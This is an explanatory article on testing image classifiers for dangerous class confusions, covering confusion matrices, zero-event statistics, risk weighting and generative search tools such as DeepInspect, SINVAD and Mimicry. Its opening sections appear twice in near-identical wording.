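# Finding dangerous class confusions in image classifiers with generated images

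## Why dangerous confusions cannot be listed by hand

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, called its label set. Each name is a class, such as "husky" or "malignant tumour". People use image classifiers to search photo collections, sort medical scans and help cars recognise what is on the road. Every classifier makes mistakes, but some do much more harm than others. Filing a husky under "wolf" in a photo album does little harm, but a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a bin may kill someone. People who use classifiers for serious purposes want to know the dangerous confusions beforehand. Photographs of every awkward case are hard to get, so researchers have also tested classifiers on generated images, which another program makes from a list of numbers or a written description.

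### What a classifier outputs, and how to tabulate its mistakes

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with internal settings that a training procedure adjusts using labelled images. For each picture, the network computes one raw number per class. Softmax then converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) notes that classifiers commonly answer with the highest-scoring class and discard the other scores. A picture of a wolf might score 0.48 for "husky" and 0.46 for "wolf", in which case the program answers "husky" and the user never learns how close the two scores were. The discarded scores are useful to a tester because they can reveal progress towards a confusion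 while the answer is still right, as when small changes to a picture of a wolf raise its "husky" score from 0.05 to 0.30.

To see which classes a program mixes up, testers run it on images whose true class they know and count the answers in a table called a confusion matrix. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, defines it as the number of images for each combination of true class and decision. Here is one with invented counts, for three classes and 50 images of each:

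| Image shows | Answer "wolf" | Answer "husky" | Answer "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 41 | 9 | 0 |
| husky | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| fox | 1 | 0 | 49 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Every other cell represents a class pair, with a source class (what the image shows) and a target class (the wrong answer). The pair's confusion rate is the cell's value divided by its row total. In this table, the program mistakes wolves for huskies 18% of the time and huskies for wolves 4% of the time.

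The order of a pair of classes affects how often the confusion occurs, and it affects the harm even more. Sikar and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier, where mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one can delay treatment until it is too late, while the reverse error leads to anxiety and unneeded procedures. Similarly, a self-driving car may hit a pedestrian it mistakes for an object, while the reverse error makes it brake unnecessarily.

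Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, average the two directions of each confusion into a single score. A set of 80 classes therefore gives 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, compared with 6,320 when order counts. They want to find classes that a network has failed to separate, rather than mistakes on individual pictures, and the average is a sensible shortcut for that purpose. It is a poor one for assessing harm, because a high error rate in the harmless direction can produce the same score as a high rate in the deadly direction.

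### Nearly a million pairs

With *n* classes, an image of any one of them can receive *n* − 1 wrong labels, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Ten classes give 90 pairs, which one person could consider in an afternoon. The usual benchmark for image classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet, and its yearly contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The contest has 1,000 classes, which give 999,000 pairs. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about eight years of full-time work.

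Most of that work would be wasted. For example, the label set includes 120 dog breeds, which alone account for 14,280 pairs of one breed mistaken for another, and few people would mind those mistakes. A handwritten list of bad pairs would be shorter, but it would include only the confusions its writer imagined. The best-known case of a confusion exposed by the people it insulted is from 2015, when Google's photo-tagging app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. A handwritten list also doesn't show which confusions the classifier actually makes, so someone might spend a week on a frightening pair that it never confuses.

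### What a test set can and cannot rule out

There are far too few photographs to measure all the pairs at once and find the dangerous ones from the confusion matrix. This is true even though one photograph of a wolf tests "wolf" against all 999 other classes, so the number of photographs needed grows with the number of classes rather than the number of pairs.

Russakovsky and colleagues report about 1.28 million training images, 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, with exactly 50 validation images per class. The organisers kept the test labels secret so that contestants could not tune their programs to them, so in practice researchers measure accuracy on the validation images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses those 50,000 images as its test set for this reason. Each image yields one answer, so 50,000 images can fill at most 50,000 of the 999,000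 off-diagonal cells, and only if the classifier is wrong every time. ResNet-50, a widely used network that Tian and colleagues tested, has a reported accuracy of 75% on ImageNet, which means about 12,500 wrong answers and at least 98.7% of the cells for class pairs left at zero. A more accurate classifier fills even fewer cells, since at 90% accuracy it makes only 5,000 errors.

What does a zero mean? Medical statisticians have had to answer this for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, work it out as follows. If the true rate of an event is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*, and the result is the highest rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence:

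upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 50 this limit is 5.8%, so a pair with no confusion in the 50 validation images may still have a true confusion rate of more than one in twenty. The 100 test images per class, if their labels were public, would only lower the limit to 3%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no harm was observed in a small trial, and the same warning applies to class confusions.

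A confusion that occurs in one of every hundred images of the source class has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50, and one that occurs in one of every thousand has a 95% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 photographs of the source class with no such confusion. To show that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Testing all 1,000 classes to that limit would take roughly three million labelled photographs, which is sixty times the size of the validation set and more than twice that of the training set. A limit of 0.1% is reasonable for a program that sees a million images a day.

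A cell with a single recorded confusion is not much more informative than an empty one, because the image may be mislabelled, in which case a correct answer is counted as a confusion. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five with wrong labels. That is a very good result for a collection of this size, but at the same rate about 170 of the validation images would be mislabelled.

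Small label sets are easier to cover, but ordinary testing can still leave gaps. Sikar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with ten classes and about 1,000 test images of each, and it classified 98.46% of the test images correctly. Several cells of the confusion matrix were still empty: no 0, 1 or 2 was classified as an 8 or a 9. They then used 1.21 million original and distorted test images to build a different table, which scores each pair by how close the softmax outputs for one digit come to the typical outputs for another. Every pair gets a likelihood above zero. I would not rely on these likelihoods for safety work, because the score is the reciprocal of a distance and would be positive for any network. The score also gives a low rank to the most common confusion in the ordinary test, a 9 classified as a 7.

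## Why dangerous confusions cannot be listed by hand

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, called its label set. Each name is a class, such as "husky" or "malignant tumour". People use image classifiers to search photo collections, sort medical scans and help cars recognise what is on the road. Every classifier makes mistakes, and some are far more harmful than others. Labelling a husky "wolf" in a photo album hardly matters, but a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a bin may kill someone. People who use a classifier for serious work want to know beforehand which classes it might dangerously confuse. Photographs of every awkward case are hard to find, so researchers have also tested classifiers on generated images, which another program makes from a list of numbers or a written description.

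### What a classifier outputs, and how to tabulate its mistakes

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal settings are adjusted by training on labelled images. For each picture, the network computes one raw number per class. An operation called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, which gives positive scores that add up to 1. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues note in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) that common practice is to answer with the highest-scoring class and discard the other scores. If a picture of a wolf scores 0.48 for "husky" and 0.46 for "wolf", the program answers "husky" without showing the user that "wolf" scored almost as high. The discarded scores are still useful to a tester. If small changes to a wolf picture raise its "husky" score from 0.05 to 0.30,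 the tester is getting closer to a confusion even though the answer is still right.

To see which classes a program mixes up, testers run it on images whose true class they know and count the answers in a table called a confusion matrix. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, defines it as the number of images for each combination of true class and decision. Here is one with invented counts, for three classes and 50 images of each:

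| Image shows | Answer "wolf" | Answer "husky" | Answer "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 41 | 9 | 0 |
| husky | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| fox | 1 | 0 | 49 |

The right answers lie on the diagonal. Every other cell belongs to a class pair, with a source class (what the image shows) and a target class (the wrong answer). The pair's confusion rate is the cell divided by its row total. In this table, the program mistakes wolves for huskies 18% of the time and huskies for wolves 4% of the time.

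So the order of a pair affects how often the confusion happens, and it affects the harm even more. Sikar and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier. Mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one can delay life-saving treatment, while the reverse error leads to anxiety and unneeded procedures. Likewise, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for an object may hit the pedestrian, while the reverse error makes the car brake unnecessarily.

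*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) averages the two directions of a confusion into a single score. For 80 classes, this gives 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, compared with 6,320 when order counts. Averaging is sensible for the paper's purpose, which is to find classes that a network has failed to separate rather than mistakes on individual images. It works poorly for finding harmful confusions, because a pair often confused in the harmless direction can get the same score as a pair often confused in the deadly direction.

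### Nearly a million pairs

A classifier with *n* classes can mistake an image of any one class for *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of true and predicted classes. Ten classes give 90 pairs, few enough for one person to consider each in an afternoon. The usual benchmark for image classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. Its yearly contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), uses 1,000 classes, which give 999,000 pairs. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about eight years of full-time work.

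Most of that work would be wasted. The label set includes 120 dog breeds, which alone account for 14,280 pairs of one breed mistaken for another, and few people other than dog specialists would mind those mistakes. Having a sensible person list the dangerous pairs would avoid the full count, but the list would include only the confusions that person imagined. Google faced a public backlash in 2015 when its photo-tagging app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, a confusion that its developers had evidently not guarded against. A handwritten list also doesn't show which confusions the classifier actually makes, so somebody might spend a week on a frightening pair that it never confuses.

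### What a test set can and cannot rule out

A confusion matrix covers all the pairs at once, but finding the dangerous ones this way would take far more photographs than are available. This is true even though one photograph of a wolf tests "wolf" against all 999 other classes, so the number of photographs needed grows with the number of classes rather than the number of pairs.

Russakovsky and colleagues report about 1.28 million training images, 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, with 50 validation images per class. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers outside the contest test classifiers on the validation images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for example, uses them as its test set for this reason. Each image yields one answer, so 50,000 images can fill at most 50,000 of the 999,000 cells for class pairs, even if the classifier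 is always wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used network that Tian and colleagues tested, has a reported accuracy of 75% on ImageNet. It therefore gives about 12,500 wrong answers, which leave at least 98.7% of the cells at zero. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes only 5,000 errors, so it can fill at most 5,000 cells.

Medical statisticians have long had to decide what a zero is worth, because in small drug trials it often happens that no patient suffers a given side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, work it out as follows. If the true rate of an event is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*, and the result is the highest rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence:

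upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 50 the limit is 5.8%, so a pair with no confusion in the 50 validation images may still have a true confusion rate above 5%. The 100 test images per class, if their labels were public, would lower the limit only to 3%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial saw no harm, and the same warning applies to classifiers.

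A confusion that occurs in 1% of images of the source class has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50, and one that occurs in 0.1% has a 95% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 photographs of the source class with no confusions. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Testing all 1,000 classes to the 0.1% limit would require roughly three million labelled photographs, which is sixty times the validation set and more than twice the training set. That limit is reasonable for a program that sees a million images a day.

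A confusion matrix cell with a single entry is not much more informative than an empty one, because a correct answer to a mislabelled image is also counted as a confusion. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five with wrong labels. That is a very good result for a collection of this size, but at the same rate about 170 of the validation images would be mislabelled.

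Small label sets are easier, but some confusions may still never appear in testing. Sikar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with ten classes and about 1,000 test images of each, and it classified 98.46% of the test images correctly. Several cells of the confusion matrix were still empty, because no 0, 1 or 2 was classified as an 8 or a 9. The researchers then built a different table from 1.21 million original and distorted test images. It scores each pair by how close the softmax outputs for one digit come to the typical outputs for the other, and it gives every pair a likelihood above zero. But the score is the reciprocal of a distance, so it would be positive for practically any network. The table also gives a low rank to the most common confusion in the ordinary test, 9 mistaken for 7.

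A confusion rate is also an average over all the test images of a class, so it can hide failures on a subgroup, meaning images that share some describable feature, such as flies on flowers. More photographs of the same sort would not fix this. If one fly picture in fifty includes a flower, the validation set holds about one such picture, and a classifier that fails on all of them can still look nearly faultless on flies. Lighting and weather raise the same problem. When Sikar and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and other distortions to their digits, average accuracy fell from 97.61% at the mildest setting to 48.83% at the harshest. They chose the settings to produce a steady decline, so the size of the drop cannot be used to predict the effect of real fog. The drop does show that rates measured on clean images do not hold for all other images.

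### Risk, and the part of it that nobody can measure

Even a complete and exact confusion matrix would not put the pairs in order of importance, because a frequent confusion may be harmless and a rare one deadly. The risk of a class pair brings in the missing pieces:

risk(A → B) = frequency of A × confusion rate(A → B) × severity(A → B)

Frequency here is the share of images in actual use that show the source class, and severity is the harm one such confusion does in that use. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The sum of the risks over all pairs, with correct answers counted as zero, is what Ferrer and others call the expected cost of a classifier. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to the special case in which all errors are equally severe. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations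 for validating image analysis, uses expected cost as its default measure for problems with several classes whose confusions differ in severity.

Frequency and confusion rate are matters of fact, however hard to pin down. They need not come from the same data: Ferrer points out that a tester can take the confusion rates from a test set and put in the frequencies expected where the program will run. (This works only if wolves in the test set look like wolves in the field, which is the subgroup problem again.)

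The severity of a confusion is a judgement, and Ferrer advises setting the costs together with experts in the task. Ferrer also notes that classification often leads to an action, such as operating, sending the patient home or ordering more tests. The same wrong label does less damage if it only leads to another scan.

An example with invented figures shows how this judgement can change which confusion ranks first. Suppose 1% of the scans in a clinic show a malignant tumour, and the classifier labels 2% of those benign and 5% of the benign scans malignant. If a missed malignancy counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the risk is 0.02 from missed malignancies and 0.0495 from false alarms, so the false alarms deserve attention first. If it counts as 1,000 times as bad, the missed malignancies carry about four times the risk of the false alarms. The order flips at a ratio of about 250,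 and no number of test images can determine whether the ratio should be above or below that.

### How programs generate test images

A generative model is a program that makes new images after training on a large number of existing ones. Most of the methods for finding confusions use a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network or a text-to-image diffusion model.

A variational autoencoder has two networks that are trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The networks are trained to rebuild images accurately, but training also adds a little randomness to each list and pulls all the lists towards one bell-shaped distribution. As a result, neighbouring lists decode into similar images, and a list drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible image. The space of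 all such lists is called the latent space. A tester can move through it in steps from the list for a handwritten 3 towards the list for an 8, decode an image at each step and note where the classifier's prediction changes. Simple variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images.

A generative adversarial network also turns lists of numbers into images, so it has a latent space, but it is trained differently. One network, the generator, produces images from random lists. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator scores as real. The results are usually sharper. However, the basic design has no encoder, so finding the list that corresponds to a particular photograph requires a search.

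A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Training adds random noise to captioned images and teaches the network to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the prompt as a guide at every step. Many such models do this in the latent space of an autoencoder and decode only the final result, which takes much less computation. A tester can change the prompt, the starting noise or the values at intermediate steps. This is a large advantage for testing subgroups, because requesting a hundred images of flies on flowers takes very little effort.

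A generated image may not show the class it was meant to show. A classifier that answers "8" to an image generated as a 3 has made no mistake if the image really looks like an 8. An image therefore counts as evidence only if it is valid, meaning that people have checked it and agree it shows the intended source class. Generators also do not produce images in the proportions in which cameras record them. If a search finds fifty valid images of wolves that the classifier labels as huskies, the confusion is possible, but the count is not a confusion rate and cannot go straight into the risk formula.

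A tester therefore has to find the ordered pairs of classes that the classifier is likely to confuse, including pairs with no recorded confusions in the test set, and rank them for human review, which requires some estimate of severity. The ranking matters because review is slow. A team with time for 200 pairs can review only about one in 5,000 of ImageNet's ordered pairs.

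## Scoring every class pair: DeepInspect and SINVAD

A team needs a score for every class pair to decide which to review first, and software engineers have built two tools that produce such scores. DeepInspect, built by Tian and colleagues, measures how similarly the classifier responds internally to two classes, without generating images. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) describes a tool of the same name that generates images and counts how often a search can turn a picture of one class into an image that the classifier assigns to the other.

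### DeepInspect: comparing classes inside the network

A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number for every image. DeepInspect counts a neuron as activated if its number is above 0.5. The neuron activation probability is the share of a class's images that activate a given neuron:

P(neuron *j* | class *A*) = (images of *A* that activate *j*) / (all images of *A*)

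Each class therefore gets a list of probabilities, one per neuron, which for ResNet-50 means 26,560 numbers. The score for two classes is the straight-line distance between their lists:

distance(*A*, *B*) = √( Σⱼ (P(*j* | *A*) − P(*j* | *B*))² )

In an invented network with three neurons, wolves have the list (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and huskies have (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The differences are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. If foxes have (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), their distance from wolves is about 1.07. DeepInspect would rank wolf and husky far above wolf and fox on its list of suspected confusions, because the network has little basis for distinguishing two classes that activate the same neurons.

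DeepInspect needs images but no labels. Tian and colleagues have in mind a customer who receives a trained classifier and has many unlabelled images to try it on. DeepInspect groups these images by predicted class, so a wolf misclassified as a husky counts towards the husky list. This does little harm when most predictions are right. But if the classifier labelled every wolf a husky, the wolf class would be empty, and DeepInspect would have no wolf list to compare with the husky list, even though this would be the worst confusion in the table. The customer also needs access to the network's internals, which rules out a classifier available only as an online service.

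To check the scores, Tian and colleagues calculated confusion rates on labelled test images and averaged the two directions for each pair of classes. They treated a pair as truly confused if its average was more than one standard deviation above the mean. Then they took the 1% of pairs with the smallest distances and calculated precision, the share of those pairs that were truly confused. For comparison, they built a simpler baseline inspired by MODE, an earlier debugging tool. The baseline compares only the weights that the network's last layer uses to compute each class's score.

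| Data set | Pairs in the closest 1% | Truly confused | DeepInspect precision | MODE-style baseline | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 31 | 31 | 100% | 83.9% | 3.2% |
| COCO with gender labels | 32 | 32 | 100% | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49 | 39 | 79.6% | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| imSitu | 50 | 31 | 62.0% | not tested | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | 4,995 | 1,073 | 21.5% | 31.9% | 1.3% |

The perfect score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, slightly overstates how well the method finds mistakes like calling a wolf a husky. A COCO photograph can show several objects, and the classifier tries to name them all. A confusion there means reporting two objects when only one is present, such as a keyboard and a mouse when the photograph shows only the keyboard. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes and one label each, is a closer match to the wolf and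 husky case, and its classifier truly confused 39 of the 49 closest pairs.

The closest 1% of pairs also leaves out most of the confusions. On COCO, it contains 31 of the 178 truly confused pairs. With a looser cutoff of one standard deviation below the mean distance, DeepInspect finds 138 of them, along with 256 false alarms. A human reviewer could check those 394 pairs in a day or two. On ImageNet, the same cutoff gives 73,971 pairs, of which 5.4% are truly confused.

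Tian and colleagues attribute DeepInspect's much worse performance on ImageNet to the data set's complex structure, which makes the lists a less accurate picture of each class. That may explain why every method did worse, but not why the simpler baseline overtook DeepInspect in the closest 1%.

DeepInspect's real precision could be higher or lower than 21.5%, because the answer key may be partly wrong. DeepInspect's recall figures imply that about 6,500 of ImageNet's 499,500 unordered class pairs counted as truly confused. If the test images were the usual validation images, the classifier made roughly 12,500 errors, too few to give 6,500 pairs two errors each, so a single recorded confusion must have been enough to put a pair in the key. Some of those entries probably come from one mislabelled photograph, and some of DeepInspect's "false alarms" may be real confusions that didn't occur in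 the 100 photographs of the two classes.

Tian and colleagues also use the distances to find bias between two related classes. For classes *A* and *B* and a third class *C*, they compute

|distance(*C*, *A*) − distance(*C*, *B*)| / (distance(*C*, *A*) + distance(*C*, *B*))

and average the result over all the other classes. A high value means that other classes tend to lie much nearer to one of the two. In the COCO classifier, skiing, snowboarding and surfing lay closer to men than to women, and the classifier labelled some women doing these sports as men. This score held up better on ImageNet, with a precision of 65.1% in the top 1% against 47.1% for the baseline.

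Some early evidence suggests that a list of suspect pairs helps in repairing a classifier. Tian and colleagues downloaded 105 photographs that showed objects from COCO's most confused pairs on their own, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. The confusion score fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for baseball bat and baseball glove, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for refrigerator and oven.

DeepInspect scores each pair of classes by a distance, which is the same in both directions, so "pedestrian taken for bin" and "bin taken for pedestrian" get the same score. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) keep the two directions separate in *The Confusion is Real*. Their method, GRAPHIC, treats a confusion matrix as a network diagram in which each class is a point and the thickness of the arrow from *A* to *B* shows the confusion rate. They train simple classifiers on the outputs of the image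 classifier's intermediate layers, which gives them a confusion matrix for each of those layers as well as for the final answer. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, they found a thick arrow from "flatfish" to "man" at an early layer and none in return, because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch.

Some of the other arrows indicated bad data. The network mixed up boys, girls and babies, and so did 31 people whom Fröhlich and colleagues asked to label the same pictures. GRAPHIC needs labelled images and a person to interpret the diagram, and it can't show a confusion that never occurs in those images.

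### SINVAD: searching for an image that crosses over

SINVAD generates new images to find confusions that don't show up in the photographs. It searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder because searching pixels directly tends to produce images that look like random noise. A classifier may label such images confidently, even though they would never occur as real photographs.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeatedly keeping the best and recombining them. Each candidate is a list of numbers in the latent space (400 numbers for handwritten digits). A search goes as follows:

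1. Take a test image of the source class, called the seed, and encode it as a list.
2. Make a starting population by adding random noise to copies of that list.
3. Decode every list into an image, run the classifier on it and compute a fitness score, where lower is better.
4. Keep the best lists. Create new ones by joining the first part of one list to the last part of another, and add a little noise.
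5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the best image.

To look for one particular confusion, Kang and colleagues define the fitness of an image *i* with seed *i*₀ as

fitness(*i*) = ∞ if the classifier's answer is not the target class

fitness(*i*) = |E(*i*) − E(*i*₀)| otherwise

where E is the encoder. Among the images that the classifier assigns to the target class, the algorithm therefore favours those closest to the seed. If the seed is a 4 and the target is 9, a good result is an image that is still close to the original 4 but gets the answer "9".

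Many of these searches fail because no image in any round gets the target answer. Kang and colleagues define a pair's class escape rate as the fraction of searches that succeed, and expect the classifier to be at risk of confusing the two classes when this rate is high.

The escape rate depends on the search set-up as well as the classifier, because the fitness function gives every image outside the target class the same infinite penalty. An image with a softmax score of 0.45 for "9" is penalised as heavily as one with a score of 0.0001. Until an image is classified as the target class, the algorithm can't favour candidates that are close to it, so it searches at random around the seed. A larger population, stronger noise or a different autoencoder would change the chance of reaching the target class. Escape rates are therefore comparable between class pairs or classifiers only when the set-up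 is the same.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small network of six hidden layers. They ran 1,000 searches for each pair and compared the results with the ordinary confusion matrix. Pairs that the network confused on the test images tended to have high escape rates, and the differences between pairs were more pronounced than in the confusion matrix. This is useful with an accurate classifier, whose error rates are so close to zero that they barely distinguish the pairs.

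In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up the labels 0 and 1 in a growing proportion of the training data and trained a new network for each proportion. The escape rate between the two digits rose steadily with the amount of mixing. The error rate on the test images barely changed until the labels were badly mixed. This is probably because a network trained on mostly correct labels still recognises a typical 0, even though the boundary between 0 and 1 has moved, and the test set has few images near that boundary.

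This is the best evidence for SINVAD, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each network and could check whether the score reflected it. But it covers only one pair of digits on a small network, and it shows only that the pair's score rises as the network gets worse. Ranking different pairs within one network is harder, because some pairs look more alike to begin with.

### A likely confusion or an ambiguous picture?

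A 4 turns into a 9 if the writer closes the top. Any path through latent space from a 4 to a 9 passes through images that could be either, and even a perfect classifier has to switch its answer somewhere on that path. A high escape rate from 4 to 9 may therefore reflect only the similar shapes of the two digits.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo provide evidence on this in a longer journal article, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024). They used a version of the search without a fixed target, which looks for the nearest image with any changed answer. For comparison, they took the same seeds and applied two standard attacks that fool a classifier by altering individual pixels. More than 500 people then rated 800 images of handwritten digits and letters, giving each image a score from 1 to 5 for how much it looked like the source class and another for how much it looked like the target class. The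 confusion score was

5 − |target score − source score|

so an image that looked equally like both scored 5, and a clear case scored 1. People found SINVAD's images more confusing than those from either attack. The effect was small to medium in size, but statistically clear for both digits and letters.

Kang and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to show that SINVAD searches among realistic pictures, where only an ambiguous picture can confuse a good classifier. But the result is a warning for anyone looking for dangerous errors, since an image isn't valid if people can't agree whether it shows a 4 or a 9. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, also found many invalid images in the output of three other testing techniques.

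Pairs of classes that look nothing alike are more interesting. Kang and colleagues left clothing out of the human study because it is hard to imagine a picture that could be both a sneaker and a T-shirt. If a search still gets from one to the other, natural ambiguity can't explain the result. Either the classifier has made a real error or the autoencoder has produced an unrecognisable image, and a person can usually tell which by looking.

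An escape rate is therefore more informative when compared with an expected value. A rate of 60% from 4 to 9 may be normal, while 5% from 0 to 1 could be alarming if earlier versions of the same classifier scored zero. The label-mixing experiment is a comparison of this kind, since only the network changes. A tester with one classifier and no earlier version to compare it with has to look at the pictures.

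### Mimicry: heading for the runner-up

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents Mimicry, a tool that gives the search a direction. It uses StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network that first converts its random list of numbers into a second list arranged in layers. In the version the paper uses for most of its tests, the first layers mainly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. A tester can therefore combine the shape of one image with the colours of another.

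Mimicry begins by generating an image of the source class and running the classifier on it. If the answer is already wrong, it discards the image and draws another. Otherwise it takes the class with the second-highest softmax score as the rival and generates an image of that class too. It then blends the two images layer by layer:

new layer = *κ* × source layer + (1 − *κ*) × rival layer

Each layer has its own weight *κ*. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise

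|*s*₁ − *s*₂| / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the softmax scores of the source and the rival. Scores of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, and scores of 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. Unlike SINVAD's fitness function, this one rewards partial progress. A second objective favours varied sets of weights, so that the search doesn't settle too early.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), which builds on Mimicry, defines targeted testing narrowly, as moving from a source class towards a specific rival that the classifier's own scores suggest. Mimicry lets the rival change during the search if another class is closer. This saves effort, but the tool as tested follows the classifier's second choice, so a tester worried about one particular pair, such as pedestrians and bins, gets an answer only if the classifier happens to rank "bin" second.

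Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the first ten classes of ImageNet, which are all fish and birds. They used one classifier design throughout and made ten images per class. The baselines were SINVAD and DeepJanus, which can't handle complex photographs because it redraws an image as outlines and shifts their control points. Weißl and colleagues describe SINVAD as untargeted and set it up that way, so their comparison doesn't measure the escape rate.

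They do report an "escape ratio", which is a different measure despite its name. It is the share of final images for which the classifier's top two answers no longer include the source class. Lower is better because the search was meant to stay on the border of the source class. On the ten ImageNet classes, the ratio was 7% for Mimicry and 59% for SINVAD.

About 20 people per data set then looked at a sample of the images and ticked every class they could recognise:

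| Data set | Mimicry: source class | Mimicry: rival class | Mimicry: any class | SINVAD: source class | SINVAD: rival class | SINVAD: any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% | 36.0% | 26.8% | 79.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% | 27.2% | 21.0% | 75.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% | 13.4% | 23.3% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 58.9% |
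| ImageNet, ten classes | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 70.7% |

Weißl and colleagues call an image valid if people recognise any class of the data set in it. By that standard, Mimicry scores highest on every data set, though only narrowly on ImageNet. However, an image shows that a classifier mistakes wolves for huskies only if people recognise a wolf in it, so the source-class column is the relevant one. Mimicry scores below 50% in that column on every data set and below 20% on ImageNet. SINVAD scores slightly higher on ImageNet, but according to Weißl and colleagues, this is because it mostly blurs the original photograph, and people can still make out what was there.

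In the Mimicry columns, people saw the source digit about as often as the rival on MNIST, so a classifier that gives the two nearly equal scores is in line with human opinion. On CIFAR-10, people saw the source class five times as often as the rival, so images with nearly equal scores there are better evidence of a fault. The samples had only ten images per method and data set, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

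### A billion searches

Running 1,000 searches for each ordered pair of classes means 90,000 searches for the 90 pairs in a ten-class dataset and 999 million for ImageNet's 999,000 pairs. Weißl and colleagues allowed at most 15,000 classifier predictions per image, and measured that SINVAD takes 3.3 seconds to use them all on MNIST and 7.8 seconds on ImageNet. At that pace, the full set of searches on one machine would take three and a half days for MNIST's ten digits and about 246 years for ImageNet.

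Running only ten searches per pair would make the scores too coarse to rank most of the pairs. By the formula for zero events in *n* trials, the escape rate could still be as high as 26% after ten failures in a row. Ten searches per pair would reduce the total to ten million, which would still take two and a half years at the same pace.

Another option is to search only the pairs that DeepInspect ranks closest. On ImageNet, the closest 1% covers 9,990 ordered pairs, and 1,000 searches for each again comes to about ten million. But this 1% contained only a sixth of the pairs that the test images showed to be confused, so the searches would skip the other five-sixths.

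Mimicry avoids the problem by skipping most pairs. It needs about 413 seconds per image on ImageNet, so generating ten images for each of the 1,000 classes would take roughly 48 days. Those images would cover at most ten rival classes per source class, all of which the classifier had already ranked close behind the correct one. *ATLAS-AL* (2026), which searches latent space using a source and target class chosen in advance, limits computation by evaluating 20 pairs for each combination of data set and classifier.

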